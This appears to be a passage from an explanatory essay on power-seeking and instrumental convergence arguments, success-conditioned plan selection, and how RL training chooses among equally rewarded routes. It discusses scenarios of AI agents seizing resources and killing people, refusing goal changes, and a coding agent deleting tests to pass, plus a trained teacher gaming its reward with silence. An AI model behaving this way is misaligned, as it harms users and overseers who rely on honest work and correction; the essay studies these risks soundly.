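*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partially defends Bostrom's thesis and drops the assumption of independence. It requires that shuffling the values doesn't change their probabilities, that no range of possible goals has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, which are assignments of probabilities to outcomes.

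The clearest case is when one option offers everything another does and more. An agent that maximises expected value never does worse in expectation by taking the larger option, and a random agent is more likely to take it than the other. If the junction in the worked case also gave access to *a*, the agent would go right whenever *b*, *c* or *d* was best, and half the time when *a* was best, assuming it breaks ties by coin toss. If the values are independent, the probability of going right is 7/8. If an option extends the available lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can improve on any lottery the other option offers, a random agent is almost certain to take it. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

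These two results don't depend on how similar the outcomes are, because the larger set contains the smaller one and the agent loses nothing. They apply to survival if an agent that stays on can get the same result by doing nothing as it would if switched off. But Tarsney acknowledges that most choices in practice close off something. Tarsney also compares options that lead to different outcomes by matching them up through shuffles. Those results are weaker and rely on treating all outcomes alike, so the three-lamps example is a problem for them too.

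Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can cover every choice unless the observer knows more about the agent's goals. Suppose an agent has two options, each with the same four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. The second lets it choose one outcome to have a probability of 1/2 and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/6. The table gives the best expected value under each option for two kinds of agent.

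| Agent's values | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which of these options gives more power depends on what the agent wants. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

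Tarsney thinks the results are most informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents that maximise expected value would want this, unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt would mean giving up a lot. If future AI systems have many rivals, and seeking power is risky and closes off other options, we may learn little from the results about what those systems will do. One agent can also gain power without another losing it. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order.

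### Does a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow finds keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In a simple case, an agent decides whether to change its desires and then chooses between *a* and *b*. If it changes them, it will choose *a*. The agent uses its present desires to compare changing and getting *a* with the better of two alternatives, keeping its desires and getting *a* or keeping them and getting *b*. If the values of these three histories are independent, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

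Protecting a goal does not always help an agent achieve it. Suppose an agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing that button makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button reverses the change. If the agent protects its goal by never pressing the left button, it completely fails to achieve that goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject goal preservation on more general grounds. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure of means-rationality, because an agent that no longer has a goal can't be neglecting the means to it.

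In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter called this a debate over words. Some agents might care about an outcome the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and the commenter thinks these are the agents to worry about, whatever this kind of caring is called.

The timing objection is stronger against some cases than others. If an agent's goal fades, the agent may not have made any mistake about how to achieve it. But suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist next year, and somebody offers to change it so that it stops making them. It still has the old goal when it decides, and accepting is a bad choice by that goal. Gallow's calculation describes this second kind of case, so the objection doesn't refute it. An observer can expect some agents to refuse such offers, but can't expect rationality alone to keep every agent's goals the same.

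### Likely steps and open routes

When option-counting works, a step is easier to predict the more outcomes it leaves open, but the rest of the route is then harder to predict. In the worked case, the agent goes right with probability 3/4, and an observer who sees this still faces three equally likely outcomes, or about 1.6 bits of uncertainty. With 99 outcomes on the right, the agent goes right with probability 99%, but about 6.6 bits remain. In the extreme case, most goals would favour gaining absolute power, but an agent that had it could do anything.

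A step can also cover many different actions. Someone who wants money can earn it, borrow it or rob a bank, and money's usefulness for most goals doesn't favour one of these over the others. A coding agent might do better on many tasks if it could read more of the developer's files. An observer who knew only this might expect the agent to seek access, but couldn't tell whether it would ask for permission or look for a way round the restriction.

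## Are most successful plans for a hard goal dangerous?

An observer who knows an agent's goal can ask what most plans for that goal have in common, instead of what most goals favour. Some people who worry about AI expect that, when the goal is very hard, most plans that achieve it would be dangerous. If nearly every plan that would cure cancer also did great harm, an agent that aimed only at a cure would probably do harm on the way.

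In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the example of inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Imagine every plan that someone could write in a formal language, with more weight presumably going to shorter plans. Draw one at random, discard it if it would fail, and keep drawing until you have one that would succeed. Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. In steps, his argument is:

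1. Achieving such a hard goal usually takes a lot of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes threats.
3. People's bodies, and the air, water and sunlight they need, are resources. People are also potential threats, since they could build a rival AI.
4. So the vast majority of plans that would succeed would kill people.
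5. Current machine learning is on course to produce something more like a random sample of these plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans.
6. So an AI system that can achieve such a goal is likely to be lethal.

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) supports the first premise. It considers AI systems that could automate large scientific projects, and a summary of the report gives the Manhattan Project and a cure for cancer as examples of the scale. Such a system has to overcome many new and varied obstacles to succeed. It could presumably also overcome people who stood in its way, but that doesn't mean most successful plans involve doing so.

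The second premise supports the fourth step only if gathering resources makes a plan vastly more likely to succeed. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 involves seizing everything within reach, and that this makes a plan 100 times more likely to succeed. Only about 9% of successful plans would then involve it. If it made success 100,000 times more likely, 99% would. The larger number may be realistic for a goal that hardly any plan achieves without vast resources, but Bensinger doesn't estimate how much seizing resources helps.

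The fifth step is an assumption about how AI systems select plans, and Bensinger admits in a footnote that neither a random sample nor a human civilisation is a good approximation of machine learning. He argues that people trust plans because most plans they meet are weak or come from human brains, which have much in common, and that neither will be true of plans from powerful AI systems. He adds that training a system to imitate people doesn't make it think like them, just as a good model of clouds isn't a cloud.

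Replying under Bensinger's essay, Quintin Pope objected that we can describe any training process as random sampling from some distribution. The description is alarming only if we know what that distribution is and how it differs from the one behind human plans. One commenter answered that any difference is enough, because a system with different tendencies from ours is unlikely to select the same kinds of plans. Pope replied that people also differ in this way without having values alien to one another, and that training on human writing passes on at least some human tendencies. Another commenter acknowledged both points but still expected trouble, and suggested dropping the random-sampling description and arguing instead that biology and culture give human plans special features that neural networks will lack.

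### How hard does the goal have to be?

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictional dialogue with the AI researcher John Wentworth, contains an earlier version of the argument. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources. They mostly do so in ways unfriendly to human values, because those values take a lot of information to specify. Even a system that only writes plans would therefore mostly suggest harmful ones.

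The researcher Richard Ngo responded in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo concluded that the dialogue hadn't shown what makes curing cancer different from chess.

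One answer was that a chess program considers only positions on the board. A planner that knew about the rest of the world might suggest intimidating the grandmaster before the game by hinting that it knows about his affair. The proportion of harmful plans therefore depends on both the goal and the actions the planner can consider. Engineers can restrict a chess program to legal moves, but nobody knows how to write a list of acceptable actions for founding a company.

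Ngo accepted that tasks become more dangerous as they get harder and involve more of the world, but asked why the danger should start at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. One commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold. Ngo also hoped that the first AI systems to make important scientific discoveries would be much worse at taking over the world than at science. If so, people could get useful work from them before Bensinger's argument applied.

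### What chooses among the plans

The AI researcher Alex Turner coined the term *success-conditioned convergence* in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026) for the claim that most plans that achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Turner, who helped prove the theorems about shuffled rewards, wanted to distinguish this claim from instrumental convergence. He argues that any statement about "most plans" needs a probability distribution over plans, and that the distribution describes how the agent selects among them. He uses the agent's "psychology" to mean anything that affects which action it computes next, such as its goals, rules of thumb or search method.

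He illustrates this with a long hallway where he has only a few minutes to spend. A one-way door at one end leads to a room with bananas, and one at the other end leads to a room with apples. Whatever he wants, the doors prevent him from eating both, but they don't determine whether he goes for the apples, the bananas or neither and stays in the hallway.

Turner represents an agent's way of selecting by a *plan-generating function*, which takes the set of possible plans and returns one of them. Two examples are:

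*f*₁(plans) = the plan with the highest probability of success

*f*₂(plans) = the safe plan with the highest probability of success

If the best plan overall would succeed with probability 90% and the best safe plan with probability 80%, the second function gives up 10 percentage points. Turner calls this lost chance of success the *alignment tax*. Its size depends on the world, but whether an agent accepts the loss depends on its plan-generating function. An agent that uses *f*₁ rejects a safe plan that is even a hundredth of a percentage point less likely to succeed than the best plan.

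For some goals, such as Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, no safe plan exists, and the danger is in the task itself. At the other extreme, safe plans are easy to find, and any danger comes from how the agent selects a plan. Bensinger's example is supposed to lie between these extremes, so both the world and the agent's way of selecting affect what happens.

Turner thinks that people who attribute the danger to the task itself implicitly assume *f*₁, which picks the plan most likely to succeed. Bensinger's thought experiment instead draws at random from the successful plans, so its risk equals the proportion of those plans that are harmful. The risk of *f*₁ depends only on whether the top plan is harmful. The two risks can still be equal. If 990 of 1,000 plans are harmful and each plan's probability of success is a random number between 0 and 1, the plan most likely to succeed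 is harmful with probability 99%.

However, the chance of success lost by choosing a safe plan depends on how good the best safe plan is, not on what share of plans are safe. In this example, the best plan overall has on average a 99.9% chance of success and the best of the 10 safe plans about 91%, a loss of about 9 percentage points. With a million plans, of which 10,000 are safe, 99% are still harmful, but the average loss falls to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

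Turner's criticism applies most clearly to Bensinger's statement that the danger is "in the task itself". It doesn't refute his whole argument, because in the fifth step he explicitly assumes something about how plans are selected. Bensinger also says that a safe system would need machinery that samples from a much narrower set of plans, so he accepts that a different way of selecting plans could remove the danger. The remaining disagreement is about how likely AI systems are to select plans that way.

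### How much selection would be enough?

*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show that "random" has no definite meaning until you specify the sampling method. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

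Differences of this size would hardly matter to Bensinger. Suppose that 1,000 plans would succeed and 990 of them are harmful. If every plan has the same weight, the agent does harm with probability 99%, and if each safe plan has twice the weight of a harmful one, the probability is still 98%. In general, with *H* harmful plans, *S* safe plans and a weight of *w* for each safe plan compared with 1 for each harmful plan,

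probability of harm = *H* / (*H* + *wS*)

A weight of 99 reduces the probability to 50%, and a weight of 1,000 reduces it to 9%. The weight needed to reach a given level of risk is proportional to the number of harmful plans per safe plan.

| Harmful plans per safe plan | Risk with equal weights | Weight needed for 50% risk | Weight needed for 1% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 99% | 99 | 9,801 |
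| 9,999 | 99.99% | 9,999 | about 990,000 |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | 999,999 | about 99 million |

One way to produce such weights is to have someone inspect the plans before they are carried out, an approach discussed, with doubts, in the dialogue with Wentworth. Suppose there are 100 harmful plans for each safe one, and an inspector approves every safe plan but also 5% of the harmful ones. Each safe plan then has 20 times the weight of a harmful one, but 83% of the approved plans are still harmful. To reduce that share to 50%, the inspector can approve only about 1% of the harmful plans, or one in a million if there are a million harmful plans for each safe one.

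An agent that selects step by step can reach these weights more easily than their size suggests. Suppose that a plan has 10 steps, that the agent can take each step in one safe way or nine harmful ways, and that every combination succeeds. Only one of the 10 billion possible plans is safe throughout, but an agent that takes the safe way 93.3% of the time at each step will follow that plan half the time. With 100 steps, harmful plans outnumber the safe one by about 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, but the agent will still follow the safe plan about half the time if it takes the safe way 99.3% of the time at each step. This works only if the agent can recognise harm at each step, and some harmful plans may consist of steps that look harmless individually.

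Bensinger's weighting by length could favour either safe or harmful plans. Suppose that each extra bit halves a plan's weight. If safe plans have to describe human values, as Wentworth suggests, they may be longer. Ten extra bits would divide their weight by 1,024 and raise the probability of harm from 99% to 99.999%. But seizing everything within reach also takes instructions, and a plan that leaves them out may be shorter. If safe plans were seven bits shorter, each would have 128 times the weight of a harmful plan, and the probability of harm would be about 44%. Bensinger claims that his conclusion holds in any existing formal language, but he doesn't compare the lengths of safe and harmful plans.

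One commenter on the dialogue noted that nobody could write a complete plan for a hard goal in advance, because it would have to cover every result an experiment might have. A short plan would have to include a step like "do some science and digest the actual results", which leaves most decisions to whatever system carries it out. To tell whether such a plan is harmful, an observer has to know both its text and how that system will make decisions.

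### Plans and gas particles

Turner's point that a different distribution is possible doesn't show that real AI systems will have one. A commenter on Turner's post made this objection by imagining two equal containers of gas, connected by an opening with a sliding door. When someone closes the door, each container will hold about half the gas. A device could in principle track the particles and open and close the door fast enough to collect most of them on one side. Without such a device, the rarity of uneven arrangements is a good first explanation of the even split.

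This explanation works so well because large numbers of particles almost always split nearly evenly. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, one side holds more than 55% of 100 particles about 27% of the time. With 1,000 particles, this happens 0.14% of the time, and with 10,000, less than once in 10²² attempts. A real container holds vastly more particles, so it makes no practical difference who closes the door or when. The commenter thought it was an open question whether choosing a plan is similar, and had no firm view.

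Even for gas, the proportion is only part of the explanation. In a related example, a gas starts in the left half of a container and spreads out when someone removes the wall that confined it. Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, rejects the view that it spreads simply because the overwhelming majority of its possible arrangements are spread out. Frigg argues that the laws of motion also have to take a system from a rare state to a common one, and for some systems they don't. An ideal weight on a spring, for example, never settles down.

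Frigg also quotes a defender of the view, Goldstein, who wrote that the dynamics would have to be "ridiculously special" for the gas not to spread out. Frigg considers this a start, but asks which dynamics count as special. The same question arises for AI systems. The proportion of harmful plans is a good guide to the risk if only a ridiculously special plan-generating function would select a safe plan, but not if many ordinary ways of training produce a function that does.

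The gas splits evenly because whoever closes the door does so without regard to where the particles are. Selecting a plan is similar if the selection depends on whether the plan succeeds but not on whether it is harmful. Developers try to make selection depend on harm too when they train a system to refuse harmful requests. In the gas comparison, they are trying to build the special device. They may not succeed, but we can't assume that the device is missing.

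The comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety* contain a similar dispute about AI goals. One commenter argued that friendly goals make up a tiny fraction of almost any set of possible goals, unless someone adds very specific information to favour them. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Very few of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but evolution made legs common among intelligent animals. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likewise compares such arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for nature to have found them at random.

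These examples show that selection can make rare things common. But evolution favoured legs because they helped animals survive and reproduce, whereas training for success alone favours safe plans only if safety also helps the agent succeed. Where it doesn't, something else has to favour them, such as human examples, penalties or habits the system had before this training.

### A weaker conjecture and how to test it

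Turner leaves open a weaker conjecture, that training a system hard for success will by default produce one that selects dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so numerous. This conjecture is about how plans get selected, not just which plans exist. It could be partly wrong, since training for success might make systems dangerous for another reason. For instance, harmful plans might be more likely to succeed, even if they aren't especially numerous.

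Researchers could test this on tasks small enough to list all the successful plans. For a coding agent, they could keep the repair equally hard and vary the number of ways to tamper with the tests, all equally easy to find and equally likely to work. If the number matters, agents trained with more ways to tamper should tamper more often. If they tamper as often with 3 ways available as with 300, something else explains their choice. Researchers could also repeat the test after different amounts of training for success.

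To measure how much chance of success an agent will give up for safety, researchers could instead make the repair gradually less likely to work and see when the agent starts to tamper. The contradictory tests of Zhong and colleagues are an extreme case, because no successful plan is safe. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5 nearly always gave up the chance of success, which shows that a trained system can choose safety even when that means certain failure, at least when it is instructed to and failure has only minor consequences.

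Results on small tasks can't show what will happen with goals like whole-brain emulation, because nobody can list all the plans for such goals and a stronger agent may find harmful plans that a weaker one misses. Measuring how much more weight agents give to each safe plan than to each harmful one, on increasingly hard tasks, would be more informative. If that relative weight stayed at 99 while the number of harmful plans per safe plan rose from 99 to a million, the probability of harm would rise from 50% to 99.99%. If the relative weight grew as fast as the number of harmful plans per safe plan, the probability would stay the same.

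## How training selects among successful routes

How much weight an agent gives to safe and harmful plans depends largely on its training. If the training reward depends only on success, a safe plan and a harmful one that both succeed get the same reward. The trained agent still takes each with some probability, which depends on the policy it had before this training and on the rule used to update that policy. In Dretske's terms, the earlier policy and the update rule are structuring causes of the agent's later choices.

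A language model usually has habits before this stage because it has already learned to predict human text. Developers then have it attempt tasks and make its successful answers more likely. If a program can check the answers, for example by running tests, they call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR.

### Equal rewards, unequal results

Suppose a coding agent repeatedly faces the same failing test during training. It can delete the test (route A), repair the program (route B) or give up (route C). A and B both earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. Before training, the agent takes A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.3.

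Every policy that never gives up earns the maximum reward, whether it always deletes the test, always repairs the program or mixes the two. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove this for any reward that is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. They conclude that which of these policies training produces depends entirely on the training dynamics.

Let the agent have a *softmax* policy. It stores one number for each route, called a *logit*, and takes each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If *u*_A, *u*_B and *u*_C are these exponentials, the probability of A is

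*P*(A) = *u*_A / (*u*_A + *u*_B + *u*_C)

and the other two probabilities have the same form. We can start the exponentials at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

The ordinary *policy gradient* method changes the logits in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Let *J* be the probability of success, *P*(A) + *P*(B). Then A's logit grows at the rate *P*(A)(1 − *J*) and B's at the rate *P*(B)(1 − *J*). A's logit therefore grows six times as fast as B's at first, even though the routes earn the same reward. This is because a small change to a common route's logit moves more probability than the same change to a rare route's.

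To find where training ends, we can follow 1/*u*_A and 1/*u*_B. Since *u*_A is the exponential of A's logit, 1/*u*_A falls at the rate *P*(A)(1 − *J*)/*u*_A. But *P*(A)/*u*_A is just 1 divided by the sum of the three exponentials, and so is *P*(B)/*u*_B. The two quantities fall at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes:

1/*u*_A − 1/*u*_B = 1/0.6 − 1/0.1 ≈ −8.33

Therefore, 1/*u*_B can never drop below 8.33, so *u*_B can never rise above 0.12. The changes in the three logits also sum to zero, which keeps the product of the exponentials at 0.018. With *u*_B almost fixed, C's probability can approach 0 only if *u*_A grows without limit, so training ends with all the probability on A. The agent earns the full reward every time it repairs the program, but the probability of a repair starts to fall immediately and ends at 0.

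The *natural policy gradient* method measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities, not the logits. The logits of A and B then rise at the same rate, so the ratio of *u*_A to *u*_B stays at 6 to 1. As C's probability goes to 0, the agent ends up deleting the test with probability 6/7 and repairing the program with probability 1/7.

| Probability of success | Deletes, ordinary gradient | Repairs, ordinary gradient | Deletes, natural gradient | Repairs, natural gradient |
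| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% (start) | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 95% | 89.1% | 5.9% | 81.4% | 13.6% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 2.9% | 84.9% | 14.1% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 85.6% | 14.3% |
| 100% (limit) | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |

If the agent had started with the probabilities of A and B swapped, the ordinary gradient would have produced an agent that always repairs the program and earns the same reward.

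### The successful policy nearest the start

The natural gradient's result is the successful policy closest to the starting one, if we measure distance by *KL divergence*. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀, this is

KL(π, π₀) = the sum over all routes of π(route) × ln[π(route)/π₀(route)]

The policy that deletes the test 6/7 of the time is 0.36 nats from the starting policy (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and no policy that always succeeds is closer. A policy that always deletes the test is 0.51 nats away, and one that always repairs the program is 2.30 nats away.

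Developers often add this distance to the objective, so that training maximises the expected reward minus β × KL(π, π₀). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, describe as well known:

π(route) is proportional to π₀(route) × exp(reward/β)

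Deleting the test and repairing the program get the same reward, so training multiplies their starting probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays 6:1 for any β above 0. If β = 1, the agent deletes the test in 74% of attempts, repairs the program in 12% and gives up in 14%. If β = 0.1, it gives up in only about 2 of every 100,000 attempts.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that training with the natural gradient for a time *t* produces exactly the policy that is optimal under the penalty with strength 1/*t*. As *t* grows, the policy converges to the optimal policy nearest the starting one. The theorem covers problems with many states. Distance is then the KL divergence in each state, weighted by how often the new policy visits that state, with later visits discounted.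 The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the starting policy gives every action some probability, that the agent can reach every state, and that training follows the exact gradient continuously, which real training only approximates.

On the empty grid, this theorem determines how the probability is divided among the 70 shortest routes. Suppose the agent initially chooses each of its four moves with probability 1/4, and a move off the grid leaves it in place. All 70 routes are then equally likely. If later moves counted as much as early ones, the routes would remain equally likely, and the agent would take the one along the top row 1.4% of the time. With γ = 0.9, later moves count less towards the distance, and the nearest optimal policy takes that route about 2.0% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the coin-tossing agent.

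In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) prove a weaker result for a method closer to practice. An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic that estimates how good each action is. Their actor is a softmax policy that starts with every action equally likely. They assume that the rewards and expected next states are linear functions of the features the agent observes. They show that the policy stays, with high probability, within a fixed KL distance of the optimal policy with the highest *entropy*, which chooses evenly among the best actions in every state.

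Hu and colleagues don't prove that the actor converges to that policy, and their bound allows a large distance between the two. With *k* actions, the bound is ln *k* + 1/(1 − γ)², or about 101 nats for four actions and γ = 0.9. The theorem rules out dropping one of the best actions completely, but an agent within the bound could still take one of two equally good actions less than once in 10⁸⁸ choices.

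### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning also favours nearby solutions in real networks, even without a KL penalty. They compared it with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a network learns to imitate answers from another source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on success. Both methods could reach similar performance on a new task, but models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost far more of their earlier abilities, such as answering general-knowledge questions or, for the robot, opening and closing drawers.

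To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. The network had to answer with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. One supervised version taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning let it settle on any mixture of correct answers. The researchers then measured how well the network still recognised pictures of clothing, which it had learned to do earlier.

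The further the network had moved from its starting policy on the digit task, the more it had forgotten about clothing. A single curve fitted to the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. For the language models, the figure was 71%. Distance therefore predicts forgetting, but this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning finds the nearest solution. Both figures also use KL(π₀, π), which reverses the order of the policies in the theorem on nearest solutions, although the theorem's version predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment.

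Another test suggests that reinforcement learning gets close to the nearest solution without reaching it. The experimenters calculated the correct answers closest to the network's original behavior and trained a network to imitate them. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. If forgetting depends on distance from the original behavior, reinforcement learning must have moved its network further than necessary.

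Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small distances to *on-policy* data, meaning answers the model itself produces during training. On the chemistry questions, a method that used only the model's own correct answers behaved much like one that also penalised its wrong answers, while a method that penalised another model's wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In most of their comparisons, removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

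*RL's Razor* also contains a theorem that policy gradient training converges to the successful policy nearest the start. This seems to contradict the three-route case, where the ordinary gradient put all the probability on A. The theorem treats training as a repetition of two steps. The first removes all failures from the current policy, and the second moves to whichever policy the network can represent that is closest to the result. In the three-route case, the first step leaves probabilities of 6/7 for A and 1/7 for B. If the second step reproduces this split exactly, training ends after one round.

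Real training moves only slightly towards this target before it draws new answers from the changed policy. With the ordinary gradient, each small step increases A's lead, so the next target has a ratio slightly above 6:1. The theorem allows inexact steps only if their errors have a finite sum. In the three-route case, the error of each step is roughly the probability that the agent still gives up. With the ordinary gradient, this probability eventually shrinks like 1/(2*t*), so the errors add up without limit. With the natural gradient, it shrinks exponentially, so the sum is finite and the theorem's conclusion holds.

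The ordinary gradient still keeps the agent fairly close to its starting policy for a long time. When the agent succeeds 95% of the time, its policy is 0.23 nats from the starting one, while the closest policy with that success rate is 0.20 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that neural networks generally don't meet the theorem's condition on which policies can be represented. Their theorem is therefore better support for the claim that training tends to stay near the starting policy than for a prediction of exactly which policy it reaches.

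### How sampling narrows the choice

Developers can't calculate a language model's exact gradient because the model can produce too many different answers. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), instead samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. All correct answers in a group get the same credit, but common ones appear in more groups and more often within each group.

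Lochab and colleagues calculate that, for two correct answers A and B, each update changes the logarithm of the ratio *P*(A)/*P*(B) on average by an amount proportional to *P*(A) − *P*(B). A larger lead therefore grows faster, and the exact ordinary gradient has the same tendency in the three-route case.

Sampling also makes the loss hard to reverse. Suppose each group contains eight attempts at the coding task. If the agent repairs the program 10% of the time, 43% of groups contain no repair. If it does so 1% of the time, 92% of groups contain none. Training can't reinforce a repair that the agent doesn't try, so a rare route can vanish even though it always works.

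Training can favor one successful route even when all of them start out equally likely. In a small simulation, Lochab and colleagues gave three correct outputs equal starting probabilities. GRPO amplified whichever one happened to come up more often, so training produced a lasting preference for an output selected by chance.

To counter this, Lochab and colleagues added a penalty that gives rarer correct answers more of the credit. They tested it on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks. The average share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO. Success on a single attempt hardly changed for two models and fell by about two points for the third. The correct solutions also contained more distinct equations, which suggests the models used a wider range of methods.

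In the three-route case, both gradient methods maximise the same expected reward, but only the ordinary gradient eliminates repairs, so the update rule causes this collapse and the objective only permits it. This doesn't fully support *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which attributes collapse to maximising expected reward and treats a KL penalty as only counteracting it. The paper's remedy, dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, would still help because it gives rarer successes a larger reward.

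In theory, a KL penalty of any strength should preserve the ratio between equally rewarded answers, but in practice it often does less. *ARMOR* (2026) argues that the usual penalty punishes a model for producing answers that were unlikely at the start, but not for dropping valid ones. Strictly speaking, dropping a valid answer is also penalized, but only slightly. In the three-route case, giving up repairs completely adds 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. With β = 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.0015, compared with a reward of 1 for success. Noise in training could easily outweigh it.

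The theoretical result also assumes that the model can represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a KL penalty on simple models that choose each symbol based only on the one before it. Across eight random starting models, training made almost all outputs valid but left very little variety. These models couldn't reproduce the ideal mixture of valid outputs, and when the reward was large compared with the penalty, the best policy they could represent concentrated on a few.

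For larger models, the effect of the penalty depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model and compared a KL penalty with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. On one task, where the starting policy was already very diverse, a strong penalty gave more diversity than replay (0.93 versus 0.56 on the paper's measure) and slightly more success. On another task, the same penalty cut the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for replay.

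Developers can also change the policy that the KL penalty compares the agent with. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), most papers include a KL penalty, but one method periodically replaces the original reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model. If the ratio of deletions to repairs has drifted from 6:1 to 15:1 by the time of a replacement, the new penalty discourages the agent from moving away from 15:1.

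Some training methods make even the ideal policy less diverse. In the *self-distillation* that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, a model learns from a copy of itself that is given a correct answer. The copy assigns more probability to answers that resemble the one it was given, which is usually a common one. Suppose that giving the copy a deletion multiplies its odds of deletion over repair by four, and giving it a repair divides them by four. If six in seven examples are deletions and there is no KL penalty, the ideal ratio of deletions to repairs rises from 6:1 to about 16:1.

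### A nearby policy can still behave badly

The successful policy closest to the starting policy keeps the starting policy's faults. If a coding agent starts out deleting tests six times as often as it repairs programs, that policy will keep the same ratio. A developer who wants repairs has to change the starting policy, the reward or the way training updates the agent.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying near a starting policy that imitates well-behaved people may not be enough either. Raising a behaviour's probability from *p* to 1 moves the policy −ln *p* nats away from the starting policy. A limit of 10 nats therefore permits any behaviour that the starting policy would show once in about 22,000 conversations, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

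Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher's side with a reward that depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited how far it could diverge from the original model over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring program rated silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the original model also assigned a high probability to continued silence, so the teacher could stay silent with almost no further divergence.

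With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the original model's teaching better than the trained model's in 89% of pairs for the larger limit and 85% for the smaller one. The total number of nats over the conversation was what mattered, and a limit per word would not have revealed the problem because the average number of nats per word was low.

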